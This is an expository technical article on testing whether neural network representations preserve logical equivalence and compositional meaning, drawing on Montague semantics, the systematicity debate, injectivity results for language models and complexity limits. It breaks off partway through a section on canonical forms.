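# Testing Whether Neural Representations Preserve Logic and Compositional Meaning

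## Logical equivalence, compositional meaning and neural representations

A neural network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so a language model must turn a sentence into vectors before it can process it. Sentences have a structure that lists of numbers do not obviously share. For example, "The door is locked and the alarm is on" has two parts and is true exactly when both are true, and a speaker can negate it, reword it or build it into something longer. Researchers in machine learning, linguistics and philosophy have tried to develop formal tests of whether a network's vectors keep this structure. The question goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks did not explain why anyone who can think one thought can also think closely related ones.

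### From a sentence to vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's starting vector in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two steps. In the first, called attention, the vector at each position receives a weighted mix of information from other positions, with weights that the network computes from the vectors. In the second, a small network transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

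In these tests, a representation is the vector of activations (the numbers the network computes for one input, unlike its permanent weights) at a stated layer and position. A ten-token sentence in a thirty-layer model has three hundred such vectors, not counting the starting ones, so "the representation of the sentence" is ambiguous without a layer and a position. The choice of position matters a good deal in models that work from left to right, because no vector at the word "loves" in "John loves the girl" can contain information about the girl.

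A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a representation, such as whether a sentence is true. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. A feature is a direction or other component of the representation that researchers take to stand for one property. If the feature is a direction, its strength is how far the vector extends along it.

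A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without labels. It is a second network, and its training pushes it to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the representation, b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary directions, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. Researchers label a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. Features describe what a representation contains, while a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that the researcher claims carries out a particular task.

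### Truth tables and entailment

Two formulas are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same cases. With two basic statements p and q there are only four cases, and a truth table lists them all (1 for true, 0 for false):

| p | q | ¬p (not p) | p→q (if p then q) | ¬p∨q (not p, or q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

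The last two columns both run 1, 0, 1, 1, so the formulas are equivalent, although they look different. A entails B when B is true in every case in which A is true, and this can hold in only one direction. The column for p∧q ("p and q") is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the column for p is 1, 1, 0, 0. p∧q entails p because p has a 1 wherever p∧q has one, but p does not entail p∧q because in the second row p has a 1 and p∧q has a 0. Formulas that entail each other are equivalent.

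In logic, p→q is true whenever p is false, but many people are reluctant to read an ordinary English "if" that way. If a test puts p→q and ¬p∨q into everyday sentences and a model treats them differently, the result may reflect how English conditionals work rather than a failure of logic. This is less of a problem for De Morgan's laws, one of which makes "not both p and q" equivalent to "not p, or not q".

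The logician Richard Montague extended the method to sentences around 1970. He replaced the rows with models, which are set-theoretic descriptions of how things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives an example in which "walk" means the set of individuals who walk and "sing" means the set of those who sing. "Walk and sing" then means the overlap of the two sets, and "John walks and sings" is true when John belongs to the overlap. Anyone in the overlap is also in the set of walkers, so "John walks" is true in every model in which "John walks and sings" is true.

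### Compositional meaning as a homomorphism

Montague's example relies on the principle of compositionality, according to which the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of how they combine. Scholars usually credit the idea to Gottlob Frege, who used it to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Linguists now treat Barbara Partee's wording as standard. A compositional semantics is any assignment of meanings that satisfies the principle.

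Montague's way of making it exact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets it out, was to require a homomorphism, a map that preserves operations. Write [a] for the meaning of a, ∘ for a way of combining expressions and • for an operation on meanings. Then the requirement is

[a∘b] = [a]•[b]

We can draw the equation as a square. The top left corner holds the two expressions a and b, and the top right corner holds the sentence they form. The bottom left corner holds the meanings [a] and [b], and the bottom right corner holds the meaning of the whole sentence. One route goes across and then down, combining the expressions and then interpreting the result. The other goes down and then across, interpreting each expression and then combining the meanings. The equation holds if both routes always give the same meaning for the sentence.

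Truth tables satisfy this equation. Let [p] be the column 1, 1, 0, 0 and [q] the column 1, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying them row by row gives 1, 0, 0, 0, which is the column for p∧q, so multiplication serves as the • for "and". Negation takes one input, and its operation subtracts each entry from 1. To test a network, researchers replace the meaning of each sentence with the network's representation of it, then look for an operation on vectors that matches each operation on sentences. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) attempts to quantify this match with "homomorphism error", a metric of how well a transformer's internal representations preserve compositional structure.

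On its own, though, the equation is too easy to satisfy. It holds trivially if every expression counts as its own meaning. Zadrozny (1994) also showed that, for any assignment m of meanings to strings, one can construct a new assignment μ that obeys μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), where s.t is the string s followed by t, and that gives back the old meanings through μ(s)(s) = m(s). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the new objects may not be meanings at all, because a person could know what μ assigns to every sentence without knowing what any of them means.

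The same trick works on a network. Even if the network gives every sentence its own unrelated vector, the equation holds as long as • can be an enormous lookup table. A test therefore needs a stated operator class, the set of functions allowed as •, such as additive functions, linear functions or small networks. (Whether any • exists depends on which inputs share a representation.) Janssen concluded in *Compositionality* (1997) that the principle is a methodological rule for designing a grammar and that no observation could refute it. That seems right for a linguist who can adjust both the syntax and the meanings. Someone testing a network has much less freedom, because once the grammar, layer, position and operator class are fixed, the equation can be false.

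### Invariance and equivariance

A representation r is invariant under a change T to the input if it stays the same, meaning r(Tx) = r(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if it changes in a predictable way that matches T, meaning r(Tx) = N(r(x)), where the function N is the same for every x.

By De Morgan's law, rewriting "not both p and q" as "not p, or not q" preserves its truth conditions, so whatever in the representation carries them should stay the same. Negating a sentence should always change its truth conditions in the same way, turning every 1 in its truth-table column into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, and a second negation should undo the first. A network that gave every sentence the same vector would pass both tests, because N, the map representing negation, could leave every vector unchanged. It is therefore also necessary to check that sentences with different truth conditions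 receive different vectors.

A test should not require logically equivalent sentences to have identical vectors. Semantic theories that equate meaning with truth conditions have a related problem, because they give all tautologies the same meaning. "Green grass is green" and "White snow is white" are true in every case, yet a person might believe one tautology without believing another. Rudolf Carnap, and later David Lewis, addressed this by including the meanings of the parts in the meaning of the whole, which gives the two sentences different meanings. Representing such sentences differently also helps a language model predict text, because wording affects which words are likely to follow. A test should instead require that some part of the representation, or something computed from it, be the same for equivalent sentences. A tester could then search for a part that happens to pass, which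 is one reason sound tests need a control that should fail, such as a network with random weights.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, built test material that includes both changes that preserve meaning and changes that alter it. Each of their 96 sets has seven sentences based on one meaning, for example that a brisk Freya helps a careful Kira. Two of the sentences express that meaning, and in 68 of the sets these two have different wording, such as an active and a passive version. The other five each make one controlled change: they replace the helper, the person helped or both, exchange their roles, or swap the adjectives. A representation should stay the same across the two sentences that share a meaning. When the roles are exchanged, it should change in a way that generalizes from Freya and Kira to any other pair of names.

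### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument centred on role swaps. They observed that nobody can understand "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", and named this property systematicity. Someone who had learned English from a huge phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but this never happens with native speakers. They explained this by proposing that speakers build both sentences from the same parts, and each part contributes the same meaning in both. They argued that thought shows the same pattern, so mental representations must have parts too.

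They extended the argument to logic. A mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" should also infer P from "P and Q", because both inferences use the same operation, detaching one part of a conjunction. They held that a network's architecture does not link the two inferences, so a network can be wired to draw only one of them as easily as both.

One of their footnotes is directly relevant to current discussions of features. In it, they discuss Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to represent John loving the girl with features such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient". If these features are atomic, "John-agent" is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle". The list of features then describes the thought correctly but doesn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

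The argument has gaps. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recalls the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection that compositional representations do not guarantee systematic ones either, since a compositional system need not contain the reversed thought. A network could satisfy the homomorphism equation on every sentence it handles and still be unable to handle some variants of those sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network can implement a symbolic system, but they did not explain how to tell when one has done so, as Lovering and Pavlick (2022) pointed out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*.

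Much of the later work tried to answer the challenge by testing behaviour, training a network on some combinations of words and checking whether it could handle new ones. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that the challenge concerned representations, and that behavioural scores can mislead in both directions. Their strongest example is COGS, a benchmark in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. The same models did much better on new sentence structures in a revised version, ReCOGS, which changed the format of the formulas but kept their meaning, so the low scores on COGS were partly due to notation.

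The dispute is still open. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examined a model by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni that several articles had credited with human-like systematicity, and found that it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training distribution. On the other side, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that tensor product representations closely approximate the vectors of a variety of networks. A tensor product representation encodes a symbolic structure as a vector by multiplying each part's vector by a vector for its role and adding the products. The two findings are compatible, because the second comes only from tasks that a simple symbolic program could solve perfectly, and a network may well have orderly representations on such tasks and still fail on rules unlike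 those it trained on.

### Present, organised and used

Part of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish three claims. The first is that the information is present, so a probe can recover it. The second is that the information is organised by the right operations, in the sense of the homomorphism equation. The third is that the network uses the information to produce its output.

None of these guarantees the next. A network that stored each sentence under an arbitrary code would contain all the information without organising it. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a probe could recover a task's hidden variables from a transformer's activations, yet the transformer failed on new kinds of problem that it could have solved using those variables. It succeeded only after the researchers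 added a component that took the recovered variables as explicit input. Use doesn't imply organisation either, since a network could use its code for "John-agent" to produce its output even if that code had no relation to its code for "John-patient".

People who explain a model by its features need to know which of the claims they have evidence for. For example, features for "not", "safe" and "legal" might be active in both "the plan is not both safe and legal" and "the plan is legal but not safe", and the two sentences would then look alike in a list of active features. But their truth conditions differ. With p for "safe" and q for "legal", the first sentence has the column 0, 1, 1, 1 and the second has 0, 0, 1, 0, in the row order of the table above. To predict what the model will do with either sentence, a reader of the list also has to know what "not" applies to and whether later layers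 use that information.

Lovering and Pavlick tested the three claims separately on image models. They used 18 classes of pictures, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of outline. Linear probes could recover the component concepts, even in classes the probes had not trained on. Erasing one concept from a representation left the others in place, which suggests a modest kind of organisation. But erasing a concept did not degrade the models' classifications as it should have if the models relied on that concept. Lovering and Pavlick left open whether the models use these concepts, because their method removed only the most salient linear direction and a better one might give a different answer.

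Cao and Wang measured how often this confusion leads to wrong conclusions. They assembled 41 cases in which they already knew whether a network used a given signal; in 34 of them it did not. Treating a successful probe as proof of use gave the wrong verdict in 13 of the 34. Interventions on the representation, such as replacing part of it with its value from another input (an interchange intervention), made 7 errors when used without further safeguards. The full protocol, which adds matched controls and checks that the altered vectors are realistic, made one error and missed none of the seven cases of real use, but gave no verdict on 6 of the 41. These results all come from T5, a family of fairly small language models, and from synthetic sentences. The protocol was least reliable on signals that are present but unused. In two separate sets of held-out controls of that kind, it recognised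 one of two and one of three.

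## When logical operations can exist inside a representation

If a network gives "The door is locked" and "The alarm is on" the same vector but gives their negations different vectors, no function on vectors can represent negation, because it would have to turn one vector into two results. When a test puts no limit on how complicated an operation may be, only collisions of this kind can rule the operation out.

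### The fibre condition

Write r(x) for the representation of an input x, and let T be an operation on inputs, such as negation. The fibre of a vector is the set of all inputs that receive it. A counterpart of T is a function N on vectors that satisfies the equivariance equation, N(r(x)) = r(Tx), for every x. Such an N exists exactly when inputs that share a vector still share one after the operation:

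if r(x) = r(y), then r(Tx) = r(Ty)

To prove this, suppose first that N exists and that r(x) = r(y). Then N(r(x)) = N(r(y)), so r(Tx) = r(Ty) by the equivariance equation. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For any vector that the encoder produces, pick an input x from its fibre and let N send the vector to r(Tx). The condition guarantees that any other input from the fibre would give the same result, so N is well defined and satisfies the equation. The same argument works for "and" with pairs of inputs, where the condition is that r(a∧b) = r(a′∧b′) whenever r(a) = r(a′) and r(b) = r(b′).

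Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, calls this an observation rather than a theorem because it follows almost directly from the definition of a function. Sun infers from it that if two operations both have exact counterparts, applying the counterparts in sequence always gives the representation of the input after both operations. An experiment that chains two fitted operators can therefore measure only the errors of those operators, not whether the representation respects composition. For example, applying an exact counterpart of "not" twice to r(p) always gives r(¬¬p), which equals r(p) only if the encoder gives p and ¬¬p the same vector.

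Linguists have the same condition in another form. Pagin and Westerståhl's *Compositionality I* gives two versions of the principle of compositionality, using an algebraic framework that Wilfrid Hodges made precise in 2001. The function version is the homomorphism requirement that each grammatical rule have a corresponding operation on meanings. Under the substitution version, replacing parts with synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole. The two versions are equivalent if every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. Pagin and Westerståhl prove this as above. They define the operation using any expressions with the required meanings, then use substitution to show that the choice of expressions makes no difference.

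Hodges's framework makes no assumptions about what meanings are and uses only the relation of synonymy. In a network, two inputs count as synonymous when they have the same vector. If the operator can be any function, whether an operation exists depends only on which inputs share a vector, and the distances and directions between vectors don't matter.

### Three encoders for two atoms

Formulas built from two atoms, p and q, are enough to show how this works. The three encoders in the table below are simple enough to check by hand.

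| Representation | Formulas that share it | NOT | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table column v | Exactly the equivalent ones | 1 − v | v × w, row by row |
| Number of true rows c | Equivalent ones and many others | 4 − c | Does not exist |
| Syntax tree | None | Put ¬ above the tree | Join the two trees under ∧ |

With the truth-table encoder, replacing part of a formula with something equivalent never changes the formula's column, so every logical operation has a counterpart.

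The second encoder keeps only the number of rows in which the formula is true. Equivalent formulas have the same count, so the encoder would pass any test of invariance under logical equivalence. It also supports negation, since if a formula is true in c of the four rows, its negation is true in the other 4 − c. But it doesn't support conjunction. The formulas p, q and ¬p all have a count of 2, yet p∧p has a count of 2, p∧q has a count of 1 and p∧¬p has a count of 0. An operation that received only the counts 2 and 2 would have to return three different answers.

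An experiment could easily miss this failure if it only conjoined different atoms, because the counts 2 and 2 would then always lead to 1. Even with a fair sample, the average score would be fairly high. Six of the sixteen possible columns have two 1s, which makes 36 ordered pairs, and in 24 of these the conjunction has a count of 1. A function that always answered 1 would be right for two thirds of these pairs, even though no function of the counts can compute the conjunction's count.

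The syntax-tree encoder gives every formula its own representation, so any operation on formulas has a corresponding operation on representations. But logically equivalent formulas, such as p→q and ¬p∨q, or p and ¬¬p, have different representations. A program could still compute a formula's truth-table column from its tree, so a network with representations like this would contain all the information needed for logical inference, but later layers would have to do all of the inference.

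A test for logical structure has to check both invariance under equivalence and the existence of operations, because neither guarantees the other. The count is invariant but has no AND operation, while the tree has one but isn't invariant.

### Linear encoders and what they discard

The condition becomes more concrete when the encoder and the transformation are both linear, meaning that each is multiplication by a matrix. The kernel of a linear encoder is the set of inputs that it maps to zero, which are also the differences between inputs that are lost in encoding. Sun states that the corresponding linear operator on the representation exists if and only if the transformation preserves this kernel, meaning that it maps every input in the kernel to an input that is also in the kernel. This follows from the fibre condition, because two inputs share a representation exactly when their difference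 lies in the kernel, and they still share one after the transformation exactly when the transformed difference lies there too.

Sun's simplest example is an encoder that receives a pair of numbers (u, v) and keeps only u, with a transformation that swaps the two numbers. The inputs (3, 5) and (3, 8) both have the representation 3, but after the swap their representations are 5 and 8. No operator can map 3 to both. A probe for u would still be perfectly accurate, so being able to read a property from a representation doesn't guarantee that the representation can be transformed correctly.

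A transformation lacks a counterpart in the representation only when it moves something the encoder has discarded into the part it keeps. If the transformation had doubled v and left u alone, its counterpart would be "do nothing", even though the encoder discards v. In language, an encoder that recorded who performs an action but not who undergoes it could support a change of verb but not a swap of roles.

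Sun also derives a formula for how well the best linear operator can do when no exact one exists. The score is 1 for a perfect operator and 0 for one that is no better than leaving the representation unchanged. Under simplifying assumptions about the data,

1 − score = κ / √(1 + κ²)

where κ compares how much discarded information the transformation brings back with how much it changes the retained part directly. In the swap example, if u and v are independent, average zero and vary equally, κ is 1 and the best score is about 0.29. The operator that achieves it sends every representation to zero. A score well above zero can therefore come from an operator that has learned nothing about the transformation except the average result. The formula fits Sun's controlled linear models closely, but at 42 sites in real image networks it predicted scores that were 0.40 to 0.65 too high, because real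 data do not satisfy the assumptions.

Sun's main experiments changed the hue of objects in images and looked for operators on a vision model's features that would have the same effect. One control was a random orthogonal operator, which rotates or reflects the features without changing their lengths and was not fitted to any data. It scored best on a geometric measure of agreement with the true hue change at 15 of the 42 sites. But it did worse than no operator when Sun looked at what later parts of the network computed from the altered features, and a detector's output had no agreement with the correct result (F1 of 0.000). The geometric measure was still useful for comparing operators of the same type, where it correlated at 0.93 with the effect on later computation. Sun's paper is a single-author preprint about colour in vision models, so the experiments are not evidence about logic or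 language, but they show that a tester who relies on geometry alone can prefer a meaningless operator to a correct one.

A poor score for a fitted operator is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the operator class may be too small. The truth-table encoder shows that the second can happen. A contradiction joined to anything by "and" is a contradiction, so "and" must return the all-zero column whenever either input is all zeros. The only linear operation that does this, even with an added constant vector, returns zeros for every input, so it can't be "and". Negation, 1 − v, is linear apart from the constant. A test limited to linear operators with an added constant would therefore accept this encoder's negation but reject its conjunction, even though the conjunction is exact.

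### Language models are almost surely injective

Enlarging the operator class creates the opposite problem. If an encoder is injective, meaning that it always gives different inputs different vectors, each fibre contains a single input. The fibre condition then holds automatically for every operation, and a lookup table can serve as the operation's counterpart on the vectors.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard language models almost certainly represent different prompts with different vectors. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right models that predict the next token, and the vector at the last token of the prompt. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, components that are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and initial weights drawn at random from a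 continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, all possible prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with zero volume, which random initialisation has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the prompts, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token at which they differ. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them together. Finally, they show that a step of gradient descent cannot move a region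 of weights with positive volume into the zero-volume set where two prompts have the same vector.

Collisions can still be created deliberately by giving two tokens the same starting vector, and the proof doesn't cover components that are not real-analytic or weights rounded to a few bits. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions, counting any pair of vectors less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not produce any collisions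 either.

These results determine the outcomes of two exact tests in advance. The model will fail a test that requires two differently worded but logically equivalent sentences to have the same last-token vector, however good it is at logic. It will pass a test that requires only that some function on these vectors match negation, but it would also pass if the operation were reversing the word order or replacing every sentence with an unrelated one. The theorem also covers networks at initialisation, so a control with random weights would get the same results as a trained model.

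Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information cannot be the reason a probe fails. This is true of the whole last-token vector under their assumptions, but it is a weak guarantee, because two vectors can be distinct yet so close or so irregularly arranged that no simple operation could use the difference. They recovered prompts exactly, including all of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, but their algorithm used the vectors at every position and tried candidate tokens one at a time by running the model on them. Such a search shows that the input is recoverable, but provides no evidence that the vectors are organised by logical operations.

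One way to make the fibre condition informative again is to apply it to part of a representation, or to something computed from it, such as the output of a probe. Many sentences can share that, so the condition can fail. Another is to allow a tolerance. Sun treated two images as equivalent if the network's outputs for them were among the closest 1% of pairs, and then checked how many of these pairs were still that close after the same transformation. Between 25% and 46% were after a change of hue, and between 58% and 82% after a blur, compared with 1% by chance. On this measure the operations exist only approximately, and blurring fares better because it tends to merge images that were already similar. (Studies of small language models take a related approach and measure the size of the composition error.)

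### The dispute over whether compositionality is vacuous

Linguists have been arguing about lookup tables since 1994, when Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, claimed that the usual definition of compositionality is formally vacuous. His theorem, that any assignment of meanings m can be turned into a compositional assignment μ from which m is recoverable, rests on the following construction:

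μ(s) = {(s, m(s))} ∪ {(μ(t), μ(s.t)) for every expression t}

In Zadrozny's construction, the new meaning of an expression s is a table. One entry gives the old meaning of s, and the others give the new meaning of s followed by t, for every possible t. These tables can contain themselves, so he needed a version of set theory that allows this. The table for "high" has one entry for "wall", which leads to a wall that is high, and another for "seas", which leads to an open sea. The idiom "high seas" counts as compositional because a function may treat every case separately.

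Lappin and Zadrozny describe and answer two 1998 replies in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier objected that μ replaces the original meanings with functions, so it isn't a semantics for the original language. They added that we might as well let every expression mean itself, which is also compositional and lets us recover the old meanings. Dag Westerståhl objected that μ achieves compositionality by giving different values to expressions that were originally synonymous.

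Lappin and Zadrozny replied that semanticists have routinely replaced simple meanings with functions since Montague. They added that a modified version of μ, unlike the identity map, gives the same value to any two expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. They also argued that where μ does separate two synonyms, the separation is unavoidable. They are right that if A and B have the same meaning but C.A and C.B do not, then no compositional assignment can give A and B the same value, which is the fibre condition again.

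Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality II*, respond that the theorem is trivial. If each expression's new value is its old meaning paired with the expression itself, no two expressions share a value, so the new semantics is compositional, and the old meaning can be recovered from the pair. They consider a new semantics interesting only if it agrees with the old one in some suitable sense, and they know of no theorem showing that a compositional semantics of that kind always exists.

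The two sides agree on most of the mathematics, and the count encoder helps show where they still disagree. It cannot support AND because it gives p and q the same representation. Pairing each count with its formula would fix this, but it would also needlessly separate p from ¬¬p. A minimal repair would separate as few formulas as possible while still determining the count. If two formulas have different truth-table columns, one is true and the other false in some row. Conjoining each with a formula that is true only in that row gives counts of 1 and 0, so any repair that supports AND must give the two formulas different representations. The truth-table encoder separates exactly the formulas with different columns, so it is the minimal repair. Compositionality is a substantive requirement here, because imposing it while keeping as many synonymies as possible leads from a simple count to the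 full truth conditions. This supports Pagin and Westerståhl's demand for agreement with the original meanings, at least when the aim is to test a network against a known logic.

Zadrozny's own solution was to restrict the functions that a semantics may use. He compared two grammars for decimal numerals. If each new digit goes on the right, the value of the whole is 10 times the value of the numeral so far plus the value of the digit, which is a polynomial. If each new digit goes on the left, no polynomial in the two values works, because the digit's contribution depends on the length of the rest of the numeral. The fibre condition gives a stronger result when numerals may begin with zero, as they may in his grammar. "5" and "05" have the same value, but putting a 7 in front gives 75 and 705, so no function of the two values can work. Without leading zeros, the value determines the length,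 so a suitable function exists, but it isn't a polynomial. A test should therefore report both whether the fibres allow any operation and whether the chosen operator class contains one.

### Scoring operations by their complexity

A tester can exclude lookup tables without choosing a particular class of functions by charging for complexity. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, define the compositionality of a set of representations Z as

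C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = [K(P) + K(W|P) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W, f)]

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something, and a vertical bar means that the program receives what follows as input. Z contains the vectors for many inputs. W is a set of "sentences" in discrete symbols, one for each vector, and P is a probability distribution that describes the language they belong to. The function f turns a sentence into a vector, and the last term, K(Z|W, f), is the amount of information needed to correct f's errors. In the general definition, P, W and f are whichever ones compress Z best, so the symbols need not be words of any human language.

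The score is high when the representations are complicated together but a short function can produce them from their symbols. If the vectors are arbitrary codes, f has to be a table about as long as the list of vectors, so the numerator and denominator are nearly equal and C is close to 1. Elmoznino and colleagues motivate the definition partly with idioms such as "he kicked the bucket", which satisfy the ordinary definition of compositionality because that definition allows arbitrary functions. Their score is also graded, so a few idioms would lower it slightly without making the whole language non-compositional.

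Anyone testing for logic already knows which symbols matter, namely the formulas. Elmoznino and colleagues provide a second version for this situation, in which the sentences are fixed in advance:

Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|Wᴸ)

It is easier to estimate than the general score, which involves searching over every possible P, W and f. Neither can be computed exactly, so researchers would have to rely on the best compression they can find. A low estimate could therefore mean either that the representations are disorganised or that the search missed a short program.

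The score also doesn't measure whether the operations respect logical equivalence. The syntax-tree encoder would score extremely well, since the trees are as varied as the formulas and a very short program turns one into the other, yet it gives every pair of equivalent formulas different representations. A high score would be evidence that the operations are simple, but a logical test would also need a separate check for equivalence.

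### Encoding a logical theory in a network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, approach the problem from the side of logic. They ask when a network encodes a knowledge base, a set of sentences that are supposed to be true. Their definition uses an encoding function, which maps each state of the network to a set of interpretations (assignments of truth values, like the rows of a truth table). It then considers the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to, and combines their interpretations into one set, M(net), usually by taking the union or the intersection. Write M(L) for the interpretations that make every sentence in the knowledge base L true. The network is a neural model of L if M(net) is not empty and lies entirely within M(L). It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, for every other set of sentences L′,

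L entails L′ exactly when M(net) ⊆ M(L′)

A neural model never settles on anything that contradicts the knowledge base. A semantic encoding also covers enough of the possibilities that one can work out from it everything that follows from the knowledge base.

Their first example has two neurons, A and B. Each is on (outputs 1) if its total input is at least zero, and off (outputs 0) otherwise. Each neuron receives a constant input of 2, plus −1 from itself if it is on and −1.5 from the other neuron if that one is on. If both are off, both have a total of 2 and switch on. If both are on, both have a total of −0.5 and switch off. If only A is on, the totals are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so both are on at the next step. The same happens if only B is on. The network therefore ends up alternating between "both on" and "both off" from any starting point. If "on" means true, these two states are exactly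 the interpretations in which A and B have the same truth value, so the network semantically encodes the sentence "A and B are both true or both false".

If any encoding function is allowed, a network with a single stable state encodes every consistent knowledge base, because the function can map that state to the whole of M(L). Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this with Hilary Putnam's argument that any physical system implements any automaton under a suitable labelling of its states. To avoid this problem, they require the encoding function to come from a stated set of candidate maps. A similar result affects interchange interventions when the alignment map can be any function.

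The strictest set of candidate maps that Odense and d'Avila Garcez discuss assigns each atom, the smallest unit with a truth value, to one neuron. This excludes arbitrary labellings, but a knowledge base with n atoms then needs at least n neurons, and no finite network can encode a theory about infinitely many objects. A more permissive set lets some neurons specify which atom is being considered while others give its truth value, so the same neurons can serve many atoms. That suits networks designed around a knowledge base. In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance which activations stand for which atoms, and they deliberately leave the choice of candidate maps to whoever applies the definition. The definition also concerns the states a network settles into, so it can show that a network respects a particular theory, but not that its vectors for p and q combine into its vector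 for p∧q.

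## Limits set by logic and by the choice of coordinates

The truth-table encoder gives two formulas the same code exactly when they are equivalent, and every logical operation on formulas has an exact counterpart on their codes. But each new atom doubles the length of the code, so with 30 atoms a code has more than a billion entries.

Most formulas have a much shorter code. We can list all formulas by length, alphabetically within each length, and encode each formula as the first one on the list that is equivalent to it. This code is never longer than the formula itself, but finding it is hard.

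### Equivalence is hard to compute

Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, call a function f a complete invariant if x and y are equivalent exactly when f(x) = f(y). An ideal logical encoder would be a complete invariant for logical equivalence. In propositional logic, deciding equivalence is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof, which here is a single row where the two formulas differ. "Complete" means that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in the class. (An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.)

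A formula is a tautology exactly when it is equivalent to the constant "true", so an efficient complete invariant would let us test for tautologies efficiently by comparing the formula's code with the code for "true". Such a test would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

First-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to propositional logic, imposes a stricter limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which first-order sentences are valid. All valid sentences are equivalent to each other, and only valid sentences are equivalent to them. If a computable encoder were a complete invariant for first-order equivalence, an algorithm could therefore decide whether a sentence is valid by comparing its encoding with that of a known valid sentence. So no such encoder exists, however long it is allowed to run.

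These results concern all formulas of every length, so a particular network could still be right about every short formula, or about nearly all the formulas anyone would try.

An efficient encoder can also satisfy every requirement except separation. One such encoder records a formula's truth value in 1,000 rows of the truth table, chosen in advance. Equivalent formulas always receive the same code, and NOT and AND work row by row, as they do on the full column. But with 30 atoms, the conjunction of all of them is true in only one of about a billion rows, so it will almost certainly have the same code as a contradiction. A test that compared only formulas that differ in many rows would miss this, so the test also needs some pairs that differ in very few.

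Testing whether two formulas are equivalent is a different task from giving all equivalent formulas the same code. Fortnow and Grochow present evidence that some equivalence relations can be decided efficiently but have no efficiently computable complete invariant, which is a code that two items share exactly when they are equivalent. This cannot happen for full propositional logic. An efficient equivalence test would make P equal to NP, and a binary search could then efficiently find the first formula equivalent to a given one, which would serve as the shared code. It could happen for a restricted set of sentences, so a model that compares two sentences correctly when it sees both may still have no shared code for equivalent sentences.

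### Canonical forms and their size

A canonical form is a complete invariant that represents each class by one of its members, as a sorted list represents a set. The best-known canonical forms for Boolean functions are ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe in *A canonical generalization of OBDD*. An OBDD is a flowchart in which each node tests whether one atom is true, every path tests atoms in the same order, and each path ends at 0 or 1.

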